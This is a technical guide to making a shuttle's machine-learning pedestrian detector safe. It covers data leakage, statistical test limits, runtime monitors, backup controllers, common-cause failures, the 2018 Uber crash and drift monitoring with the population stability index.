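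For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random in these same proportions. All six interviewees who prepared data or built models had encountered leakage, though some only in academic or personal projects. Those who encountered it at work said they had caught it in early trials, but interviews cannot reveal leakage that nobody noticed.

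Medical researchers make the same mistake with scans. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) describes a model tested on lung scans from 110 patients. The model was right 81.3% to 83.1% of the time when the researchers kept each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set, and scored higher when they split the images individually.

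The remedy is to split the data into training and test sets by group instead of by image. The shuttle's team can link any two images that share a drive, a street, a person or an original photograph, and keep each linked group in one set. If an actor in a wheelchair appears on two streets, all the images from both streets go into the same set. The team should split the data before it darkens or duplicates any images, so that a copy and its original can't end up in different sets.

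In some public datasets, the training and test sets often include the same locations. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on two such driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. When researchers separated the locations, map-making models scored significantly lower, which cast doubt on earlier conclusions about which designs worked best.

Using separate streets for training and testing can be stricter than necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan don't count conditions shared by the training and test data as leakage if the claim is about those same conditions. If the shuttle will only drive one route, the team could train and test on the same streets, split the images by date and person, and limit its claim to that route. The team keeps its stricter rule because the operator may open new routes.

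To find leaks, Babu's interviewees compare the GPS positions of images and look for near-identical images. A perceptual hash helps find these because, unlike SHA-256, it barely changes when an image is slightly darkened or shrunk. A pretrained vision model can find looser matches by comparing its internal representations of the images, but someone has to choose a similarity threshold. Both methods can miss that two images show the same street from opposite directions, which their GPS positions would reveal.

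Very good results can also be a warning sign. One engineer became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in situations for which the team had little data. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes as other signs.

Some datasets lack the records needed for a proper split. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) uses 1,224 public images from 230 patients, but there is no record of which images belong to which patient. The only available check was to compare pixels for duplicates, which could miss two different images of the same patient's tissue. The shuttle's team should therefore record the drive, street and any actors when it films, because it may be impossible to identify them later.

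### Tuning until the test is passed

A test set also loses its independence if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose the team builds 20 versions of its detector, all with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each on 300 independent clips. By chance, the best version will typically score about 93%. If the team picks that version and reports its score, it will overstate the detector's success rate by about three percentage points.

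*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares four kinds of leakage across 2,047 datasets and finds that selection leakage has the largest effect. The author has not yet published the raw results and also develops software meant to prevent all four kinds, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

Repeatedly re-splitting the data causes a similar problem. After five fresh 70:30 splits, only about one image in 400 would never have been in the training set. A verification engineer told Babu and colleagues that constant re-splitting leaves no valid test set.

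The team should make all its choices using validation data, then run the chosen model once on a fixed test set. It should log every use of the test set, including failed runs. If a failure leads to a change in the model, the team needs new test images for the next attempt and can move the old ones into the training data. If the old and new images are equally difficult, a large gap between the model's scores on them suggests that the team had tuned the model to the old set.

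### Test images inside a downloaded model

The shuttle's detector starts from a public vision model, whose makers may have trained it on images from across the web. If the team tests the detector on a public dataset, that training may have included some of the test images. The team cannot prevent this by splitting its own data carefully.

*Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) warns that two public datasets can share source images or patients, so testing a model on one after training it on the other may overstate how well it works on new patients.

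If the publisher lists its training images, the team can compare them with its test images. If not, the team can try membership inference, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a sample, such as unusually high confidence. Abbaspour and colleagues mention such methods for models that combine vision and language, but only as a starting point. It is safer to take new test images after the model's release and keep them private, because the released model can't have been trained on them.

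### A separate team for the verification data

Hawkins and colleagues say the verification data must stay hidden from the developers, who use their own development and test data until they consider the model ready for release. If developers saw a verification image that the model failed on, they could find a version of the model that handles that image but still fails on similar ones.

The people who collect verification data also need what the guidance calls "a different mindset", because they are trying to make the model fail. A developer who knows that the detector performs poorly with umbrellas may unintentionally film fewer of them.

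AMLAS asks for testers to be independent of developers in proportion to how critical the model is, and says that separate teams or organisations "may be necessary". It also requires a log of how the testers kept verification data from the developers. For the shuttle, where a miss could kill someone, a separate team seems justified. That team should write its own labelling checks so that it doesn't repeat the developers' labelling errors.

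The arrangement slows development, because developers can't fix a failure they know nothing about. The testers could report that the detector misses children at dusk without handing over the images. Even that report gives the developers some information about the test, so the testers should keep several sealed batches of images and open a new one for each release.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

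These totals do not show what share of published work has leakage, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. More recent medical reviews report very different results. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026) found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split their images by patient, but *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. That rating relies on what the studies reported, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that errors in the code may not be visible in a paper.

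The errors can overturn a conclusion. Several political science papers claimed that complex models predicted civil wars much better than older statistical methods. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared.

### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or organisations that had no part in building it. A well-known example is the test of a model from Epic Systems, an American hospital software company. The model warns staff when a patient may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

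Epic had reported that its sepsis model scored 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but in Michigan the model scored 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Part of the gap came from how the two sides defined the onset of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing records and counted sepsis from when a clinician acted on it. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. One of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was less useful to hospitals. Later studies still found weak performance, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*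 (2026) reports a combined score of 0.65 over 922,754 cases.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input partly reveals the answer. Splitting the data by patient or hospital would not remove this leakage. Someone who knows the job has to check whether each input would be available, and still useful, when the model makes a prediction.

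Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the original scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. But each health system had first adjusted the new version using its own past patients, so these scores do not show how well it would work at a hospital that skipped that step.

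The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more sepsis cases. A shuttle operator that buys a detector from another city should therefore test it on its own route, with its own camera and the threshold it plans to use.

### What a test without failures proves

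Suppose the separate team tests the shuttle's detector on 3,000 images of pedestrians and the detector misses none of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because the images may not include the rare cases in which it fails.

If the detector misses a share *p* of people, it has a chance of 1 − p of finding the person in one image, and (1 − p)ⁿ of finding everyone in *n* independent images. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

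(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n*, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The test is hard to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the required limit, has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 images without a miss. One miss raises the limit that the test can support to about 0.16%. The team then has to report that figure or collect more images, because retraining the detector and testing it again on the same images would bring back the tuning problem.

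The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 images are 30 video sequences of 100 nearly identical frames each. If the detector finds the person in the first frame of a sequence, it will almost certainly find them in the other 99. The effective number of trials may then be close to 30, which would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 9.5%.

Frames that differ more from each other count for more. Survey statisticians use this approximation:

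effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the number of frames in each sequence and *r* measures how alike the results within a sequence are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With r = 0.1, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the limit is 1.1%. *r* can't be estimated from a test without failures, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count sequences rather than frames, or even nights of filming if all the sequences from one night show the same fog.

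Medical datasets are clustered in the same way. *MalariaNet* (2026) describes a public set of 27,558 blood cell images that came from only about 200 patient slides. If a model made no errors on any of them, the upper confidence limit on its error rate would be about 0.01% if each cell counted as an independent sample, but 1.5% if each slide did. *PathoSafe* (2026) reports that such clustering breaks the independence assumption behind a formal statistical guarantee.

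### The cost of 54 separate claims

A limit of 0.1% from 3,000 images applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Spread evenly over the shuttle's 54 combinations, 3,000 images give about 56 for each, enough to support a limit of only about 5% for any one combination. To show a limit of 0.1% for every combination, the team would need 54 × 3,000 = 162,000 independent images without a miss. At 500 encounters a year, one shuttle would take 324 years to meet that many people, and longer to meet enough people in rare combinations, such as wheelchair users in night fog.

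Even 162,000 images would be enough only to support each claim separately. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.1% in all 54 combinations, two or three would pass by luck on average. To be 95% confident in all 54 claims at once, the team would need about 7,000 images per combination, or about 377,000 in total.

The team could test fewer groups. If it grouped images only by light and visibility, it would have six groups and need 18,000 images. But each group would contain nine combinations with about 333 images each, so the limit for a single combination would be looser, at about 0.9%. Merging groups makes sense where the team has good reason to expect similar performance, for example in dry weather and light rain, but not where it suspects a weakness.

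The team could also make a weaker claim. If it tests 300 independent encounters for each combination and finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1% for each combination. This takes 16,200 encounters, the number already in the data requirements. The team's current target of 90% per half-second window is even weaker.

A simulator could produce 162,000 images in a few days, but the result would put an upper bound on the miss rate only in the simulator. To apply that bound to the street, the team would have to film a sample of the same scenes and check that the detector succeeds and fails on the same ones in both the real and simulated versions. Simulated images can also be less independent than they look, because thousands of scenes may reuse the same few human figures. Simulation is more useful for finding combinations that the detector handles poorly, which the team can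 then test with real recordings.

Finally, the team can set a looser requirement for the detector and rely more on other parts of the shuttle. If a separate sensor stops the shuttle for 90% of the people the detector misses, a detector miss rate of 1% gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%. The team would then need 16,200 encounters to test the detector instead of 162,000. It would also need evidence that the sensor works in the cases where the detector fails.

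## Designing the system so that bad data does not cause an accident

A separate sensor is one of several parts that can keep the shuttle safe when its detector is wrong. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says that a team must either show that data has the required properties before the system uses it, or give the system adequate defences, such as these parts, against data that lacks them.

The team can take months to check its training images, but operational images arrive live, so the shuttle has a fraction of a second to decide whether to rely on each one. The club also wants systems to withstand unknowns, such as gaps in the data that nobody has noticed, and checks before use can't cover those.

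However, defences in operation cannot replace good training data. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of data quality and found that runtime monitoring was the largest group of methods. A runtime monitor checks inputs, outputs or the system's state during operation and can trigger a safe response. The review warns that early faults can become part of the training data used as a baseline and then stay hard to detect in operation. If poisoned images of people with the patterned umbrella got into the shuttle's training data, a monitor that compares new images with that data would not flag the umbrella as unusual.

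The shuttle's team can combine six kinds of defence.

| Defence | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Validity checks on inputs | A frozen camera; a late or garbled image | A clear image of someone the detector can't recognise |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Odd lighting, heavy noise, scenes unlike the training data | Ordinary-looking scenes that the detector gets wrong |
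| Bounds on outputs | A detected person who vanishes or jumps 10 metres between images | A person the detector never reported |
| Simple backup controller | Any camera or training fault, if its own sensor registers the obstacle | Errors in its own sensor or in its braking figures |
| Diverse redundant channels | A fault in one channel | A fault that all channels share |
| Safe degradation | Faults that another defence has detected | Undetected faults; dangers that stopping creates |

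### Checking inputs and outputs

The simplest checks need no machine learning. A short program can confirm that each image arrived on time and has the right dimensions. It can also compare each image with the one before. A working camera always adds a little random noise, so two identical images in a row suggest that the camera has frozen. Checking the average pixel value would show if someone had deleted the rescaling step from the configuration file.

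Checksums, short numbers computed from each message, detect most transmission errors, but about one random message in 65,536 passes a 16-bit checksum. If a transmitter failed as in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's data-link example and sent 200,000 meaningless messages a second, about three a second would look valid. The receiver should therefore count the messages that fail as well as discard them, and when nearly all fail, it should also reject the few that pass.

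Other checks compare the shuttle's surroundings with its operating domain. The operator's ban on foggy nights, for example, needs an instrument that measures visibility and a rule that keeps the shuttle from driving when visibility is below a set limit. Engineers can verify such a rule in full because it involves only a few numbers, but these checks can't detect a condition that nobody wrote a rule for.

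Checks on the detector's output rely on what is physically possible. A person can't move 10 metres in a tenth of a second, and someone who was 12 metres ahead a moment ago is probably still there. If the detector loses that person, the software can keep them in its map of the street for another second or two. It should do the same if the detector starts to classify the person as a cyclist.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

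An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the model's training data. A simple monitor measures properties such as an image's brightness and flags extreme values. Other monitors record where the training images lie in the model's internal representation and flag any new image that is far from its nearest neighbours among them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes detecting single unfamiliar inputs from detecting shifts across the data as a whole. An emergency response depends on detecting single unfamiliar inputs.

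Suppose the shuttle's monitor catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, 10,000 inputs would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are real. The monitor reduces the share of the detector's inputs that are unfamiliar from 1% to 0.2%. But if each input is half a second of video, a ten-hour day contains 72,000 inputs and 4,140 alarms, or about one every nine seconds, so a shuttle that stopped for each alarm would hardly move.

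Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more unfamiliar inputs. If a monitor caught every unfamiliar input but had the same 5% false-alarm rate, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 80% of them and had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 62% of its alarms would be correct.

The team could also have the shuttle react only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would leave about nine a day. In practice they tend to come in groups, because a strange shadow lasts longer than half a second, so the true number would be higher. The chance of catching an unfamiliar scene in its first three half-seconds would also fall to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. While it waited, the shuttle would travel 7.5 of the 10 metres in which it has to find a person.

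If six out of seven alarms are false, a supervisor in the control room will soon dismiss them all by habit, including the real ones. Engineers may also add a delay or switch off the response. Too many false alarms can therefore leave the shuttle with less protection than its design suggests.

### Recent tests of monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits of a normal approach. Another flagged images with extreme brightness, colour saturation, detail or edge density. The third recorded the range of the model's internal values during correct detections and flagged values outside it.

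Without a monitor, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. An answer counted as wrong if the model's box did not closely fit the runway. The percentages in the next table are shares of all the test images, except those in the last column, which are calculated from the other columns.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
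| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the model's errors, but they discarded 40.8% of all images. They caught errors on 9.7% of all images, while discarding the same number at random would have caught errors on about 8.2%. The images that passed were only slightly more reliable than the full set.

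Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so better monitors may exist. Some of the rejections are also defensible, even if the model happened to be right, because the aircraft was outside the positions the team had designed the system for. The team concludes that monitored systems like this one are not available often enough for safety-critical use.

The monitors did better on some kinds of damaged image. When the researchers added heavy noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor of image properties rejected every image, but the monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7% of them, perhaps because the noise disturbed the internal values it checked. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor of image properties caught errors on only 6.0%, because the blur left the four properties it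 measured within their usual ranges.

A detector can miss people even in familiar images, so Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict these misses directly. The monitor compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a separate, general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two don't match. The researchers tested it on 2,693 everyday photographs, using a setting that gave 5% false alarms on a separate set of images.

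With no monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. It found 65.1% to 65.5% in the images that each of three standard out-of-distribution methods accepted, and 84.5% in those that the new monitor accepted. It therefore still missed about 15 in 100 people in images that the monitor passed as safe. The gain may also come partly from rejecting crowded images, which are more likely to contain a missed person, and a shuttle can't avoid crowded streets as easily as a monitor can reject crowded images.

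The advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of people in the images that the new monitor accepted and 68.3% in those accepted by the best of the three standard methods. On sketches, two of the standard methods did better than the new monitor. The new monitor needs labels to learn which people the detector missed. If labellers overlooked people in dark clothes, it would learn to accept those images as safe.

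### A simple controller that takes over

A monitor needs a safe controller to switch to. In a simplex architecture, a complex controller normally drives the vehicle, and a simple one takes over before the vehicle leaves the conditions in which the simple one can keep it safe. Engineers can verify the simple controller thoroughly because it does very little.

For the shuttle, the simple controller could use a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It would not need to recognise people. It would limit the shuttle's speed so that it can always stop before the nearest object in its path. With the shuttle's usual reaction time (0.6 seconds), wet-road braking and 2-metre gap, a speed of *v* metres a second requires this distance in metres:

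distance = 0.6v + v²/5 + 2

At full speed this gives 10 metres. If the lidar detects something 6 metres ahead, the highest safe speed is 3.2 metres a second, or 11.6 km/h. The controller brakes whenever the shuttle exceeds the limit, whatever the camera's detector reports. A backdoor, a wrong label or a gap in the training data can't affect the controller, because it was not trained on data.

The controller still depends on a few numbers, such as the braking distance, which might be 20 metres on ice instead of 5. The formula also assumes that the object isn't moving towards the shuttle, and it can't prevent a collision with someone who steps out 3 metres ahead. Simple rules cause needless stops as well, since a lidar may register a plastic bag as an obstacle.

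This approach works only if an instrument can measure the danger directly. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use neural networks for vision because no straightforward alternative exists. The shuttle can measure the distance to an obstacle, but no simple instrument can check whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. The backup for a model that reads X-rays is usually a doctor, who needs enough time and information to disagree with it.

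### When two sensors miss the same person

A team can also run two full detection channels and brake if either finds a person. Misses tend to persist during an encounter, so suppose the shuttle's camera channel misses 1% of pedestrians for the whole encounter, and a lidar channel with its own learned detector also misses 1%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of encounters, or one in 10,000, which exactly meets the shuttle's safety requirement.

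Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a shared cause that makes both fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With *p* as each channel's miss rate and *c* as the share of misses with a common cause, the joint rate is:

joint miss rate = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

For the shuttle, this gives 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009², or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the rate for independent channels. At 500 encounters a year, both channels would fail together about once every two years, instead of once every 20 years.

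| Misses with a shared cause | Joint miss rate | Average time between missed people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 20 years |
| 1% | 0.02% | 10 years |
| 10% | 0.11% | 22 months |
| 50% | 0.50% | 5 months |

A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would keep the joint miss rate at 0.1% even if the channels' other misses never coincided.

Some shared causes are physical, such as thick fog that blocks both light and lasers. Data creates others that are harder to see:

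- **Shared recordings.** If the team records camera and lidar data on the same drives, both sets lack the same people. Neither channel learns to recognise a wheelchair user in night fog.
- **Shared labels.** It is hard to recognise people in lidar data, so labellers might draw boxes on the camera images and have software copy them to the lidar data. Anyone they overlook in the images is then unlabelled in both sets, and both channels learn to ignore such people, even if the lidar measured them clearly.
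- **Shared instructions.** Two labelling firms that follow the same instructions may both leave out people on scooters.
- **Shared software.** If one program combines both sensors' data before classifying objects, a mistake in that program affects both.

The team can reduce these causes by using different drives, labellers and instructions for each channel. The simple lidar controller reduces them further because it needs no training data or labels.

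The team should measure how often the channels fail together instead of assuming that different sensors fail independently. It can collect 100 encounters in which the camera channel missed someone and count how many of those people the lidar channel also missed. The expected count is one if the channels fail independently, and about 11 if 10% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss. Collecting these cases takes about 10,000 encounters at a 1% camera miss rate, compared with about 30,000 to test the 0.01% joint miss rate directly.

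### The missing backups in the 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from the vehicle's data.

The vehicle had lidar, radar and cameras, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software combined data from all three kinds of sensor to classify each object. It switched her classification several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. Three kinds of sensor gave little protection because one classification stage handled all their data.

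Uber's software also made no allowance for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. The company knew that people do this, since it trained its vehicle operators to deal with them, and some operators reported encountering them.

The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Several backups could still have helped at that point or earlier.

| Backup | State that night | Reason |
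|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit couldn't prioritise between their commands |
| Hard braking by Uber's system | On hold for one second, then ruled out because it could no longer prevent the crash | Uber feared that false alarms would cause needless hard braking |
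| A second operator | Absent, because Uber had dropped the role about five months earlier | A tablet had made it easier to take notes during tests |
| The remaining operator | Looking down for five of the last six seconds | She was streaming a television show, and supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. They also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and that operators tend to become more complacent the more reliable the system is. A human supervisor is therefore a weak backup both when false alarms are frequent and when failures are rare.

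Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

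Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, with two operators in each vehicle. It had previously switched off Volvo's backup system because of a conflict with its own radars. By the time testing resumed, Uber had resolved the conflict by moving its radars to another frequency, so Volvo's system could stay on.

Uber had a reason for each of its decisions, but together they left a distracted operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. NTSB investigators concluded that the effect of removing one safeguard depends on which others remain. The shuttle's team should therefore review all the shuttle's backups together before changing any of them. If the team delayed braking to avoid false alarms, for example, it would have to show that the lidar controller could still stop the shuttle in time.

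### What to do after rejecting data

Once the shuttle rejects its camera images, it needs a fallback. If the software kept using the last image it accepted, the shuttle would travel 50 metres in ten seconds while relying on a picture of a street it had already left. The 2020 team in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's account overlooked this hazard of prolonged rejection.

The shuttle's plan could set a response for each length of interruption:

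| Time since the last accepted image | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Slow to 9 km/h |
| 2 seconds | Stop and switch on the warning lights |
| 30 seconds | Connect the passengers to the control room |
| 10 minutes | Send staff to drive the shuttle away by hand |

With its usual reaction time and braking, the shuttle stops about 12 metres beyond the point where it took the last good image, within the 20 metres of street that the image covered. Someone could still step into its path before it stops, so the lidar controller must stay on throughout.

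Slowing down can also keep the shuttle useful in poor visibility. At half speed, the detector still takes two seconds, but the shuttle travels less far in that time and stops sooner, so it can start detecting people at just under 10 metres instead of 20. But the team's test data covers only people between 20 and 10 metres away. At shorter distances, a person looks much larger and may be partly outside the picture, so the team needs test data for the slower mode before relying on it.

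Stopping isn't always safe. If the route crosses a tramline, the shuttle should clear the tracks at walking pace under the lidar controller before it stops. An aircraft on its final approach can't stop, so it needs another means of guidance or a pilot who can take over.

A cause that affects every vehicle can also overwhelm the people who have to help. Suppose fog stops all 12 shuttles at once, and the operator has two recovery crews that each need ten minutes per shuttle. The passengers in the last two shuttles would wait up to an hour, and some would probably get out and walk along a foggy road. The operator could reduce this risk by calling the shuttles in when fog is forecast.

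The plan also needs a rule for when a stopped shuttle can restart. If one good image were enough to restart it, a shuttle at the edge of a fog bank might stop and start every few seconds. The team could require ten seconds of accepted images before a restart, and send a shuttle back to the depot after its third stop in an hour.

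## Watching operational data and deciding when to retrain

The shuttle fleet can become more dangerous even when every image passes the shuttle's checks. Suppose the operator adds evening runs. The detector's training data included night scenes, so no monitor rejects them, but the detector misses more people at night and the shuttles now encounter more people then. To notice this, the team has to compare recent operational data with the data it tested on.

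### What can change, and what shows without labels

Engineers distinguish three changes, which can happen together.

| What changes | Example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | Evening runs raise the share of night scenes | Yes, if the team records the right conditions |
| How often an outcome occurs (label shift) | A new school doubles the share of scenes with a person in the path | Partly, from the detector's reports |
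| What an input means (concept drift) | A new law counts scooter riders as pedestrians | No |

For the school, suppose the detector reports someone in 90% of scenes that contain a person and in 1% of those that don't. When 2% of scenes contain a person, it reports one in 2.78% of all scenes. If that figure rises to 4.56%, the team can work backwards:

share with a person = (4.56% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 4%

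The result holds only if the detector's two error rates have stayed the same. For example, a new life-size poster of a footballer would also raise the number of reports.

Banks have long had to wait to find out whether their models' predictions were right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes models that predict which customers will default on a loan. If a bank accepts 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, it must wait a year to see whether about five default. In the meantime, it can check whether its new customers resemble those it built the model on. But that check may not detect the problem when inflation makes the same kind of customer less able to pay.

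The shuttle's team could have annotators label a month of encounters and count the misses, but dangerous errors are too rare for this to work quickly. Twelve shuttles, each with 500 encounters a year, have 500 a month in total. At a miss rate of 0.28%, the team would expect 1.4 misses a month, and at twice that rate it would expect 2.8. An alarm set at three or more misses would go off in about 17% of normal months and in only 53% of months with the doubled rate. The team still needs labels to detect a change in meaning, but watching the inputs can give an earlier warning.

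A 2024 study by Kore and colleagues, which NSA cites, supports watching both a model's performance and its inputs. The study tested drift detection on hospital X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged. Measured performance was a poor guide to whether the inputs had changed, and detecting the change depended heavily on the number of images.

### Drift or attack

Drift and an attack on the model can both show up as a falling detection rate or a growing share of unusual images. NSA proposes telling them apart by speed. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while sudden, large ones are more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a big effect quickly.

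The rule is a reasonable first guess but a poor basis for a conclusion. One of NSA's own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which is a sudden change but not an attack. An attacker can also change the data gradually. Someone who used the shuttle's report button to add one poisoned clip a week would add 52 in a year, perhaps enough to plant a backdoor, without any sudden change in the data.

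The team should check where the change in the data is concentrated. A new season affects every shuttle, while a faulty camera affects only one. If the unusual clips come from a few passenger accounts or a single labeller, the team should suspect tampering. Whatever the cause appears to be, it should keep the original recordings and access logs, since it can't recover them later if an innocent explanation proves wrong.

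### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie and colleagues describe as something of an industry standard in credit scoring, measures how far a set of proportions has moved:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

It equals the KL divergence from the old shares to the new plus the KL divergence from the new to the old, so swapping the old and new shares doesn't change the result.

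Suppose the shuttle's evening runs change the mix of encounters as follows.

| Light | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 50% | 0.067 | 0.1% |
| Dusk | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Night | 10% | 30% | 0.220 | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.287 | |

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a major change, so 0.287 would raise the alarm. The overall miss rate is each condition's share multiplied by its miss rate:

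before: 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.28%

after: 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.3% + 0.3 × 1.5% = 0.56%

The share of people the detector misses has doubled, although nobody has changed the model and its miss rate has not risen in any light condition.

The old shares should stay fixed at the mix for which the team accepted the risk. If the night share grew by two percentage points each quarter and the team compared each quarter only with the one before, the index would never exceed about 0.004, even after the share had tripled.

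Averages can hide changes too. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that if one shift makes customers look riskier and another makes them look safer, the average predicted risk may stay the same. They advise checking the original values as well as the groups. If the operator moved its night runs from a lit high street to the unlit harbour road, the share of night encounters might still be 10%, but a record of brightness would show the move.

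### Setting the alarm from the hazard

The levels of 0.1 and 0.25 come from credit scoring. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace them to a writer named Lewis and call such rules of thumb difficult to justify statistically. One alternative is a critical value, a level that the PSI would rarely exceed by chance. To find it, the team can draw 500 encounters at random from the old mix, calculate the PSI, and repeat this thousands of times. Only about 5% of the results will exceed 0.012, which is therefore the critical value. With 50 encounters, the critical value is about ten times higher.

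A critical value helps the team judge whether a change is real, but it doesn't measure danger, and with enough encounters even a trivial change will exceed it. The customary levels don't measure danger either. If the operator cut its evening service so that 90% of encounters took place by day, 8% at dusk and 2% at night, the miss rate would halve to 0.14%, but the PSI would be 0.29, the same as for the change that doubles the miss rate.

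A safety team should start from the harm it has agreed to tolerate. The shuttle may fail to detect at most one person in 10,000. Suppose tests show that the lidar controller stops the shuttle for 97.5% of the people the detector misses. The detector's own limit is then:

0.01% / 2.5% = 0.4%

If dusk stays at 20% of encounters, the detector reaches this limit when night makes up about 18.6% of them. The PSI is then only 0.064, so a team that waited for it to reach 0.25 would keep running shuttles that no longer met their safety requirement. With the new mix, the expected time between missed people falls from about 29 years per shuttle to 14, below the required 20.

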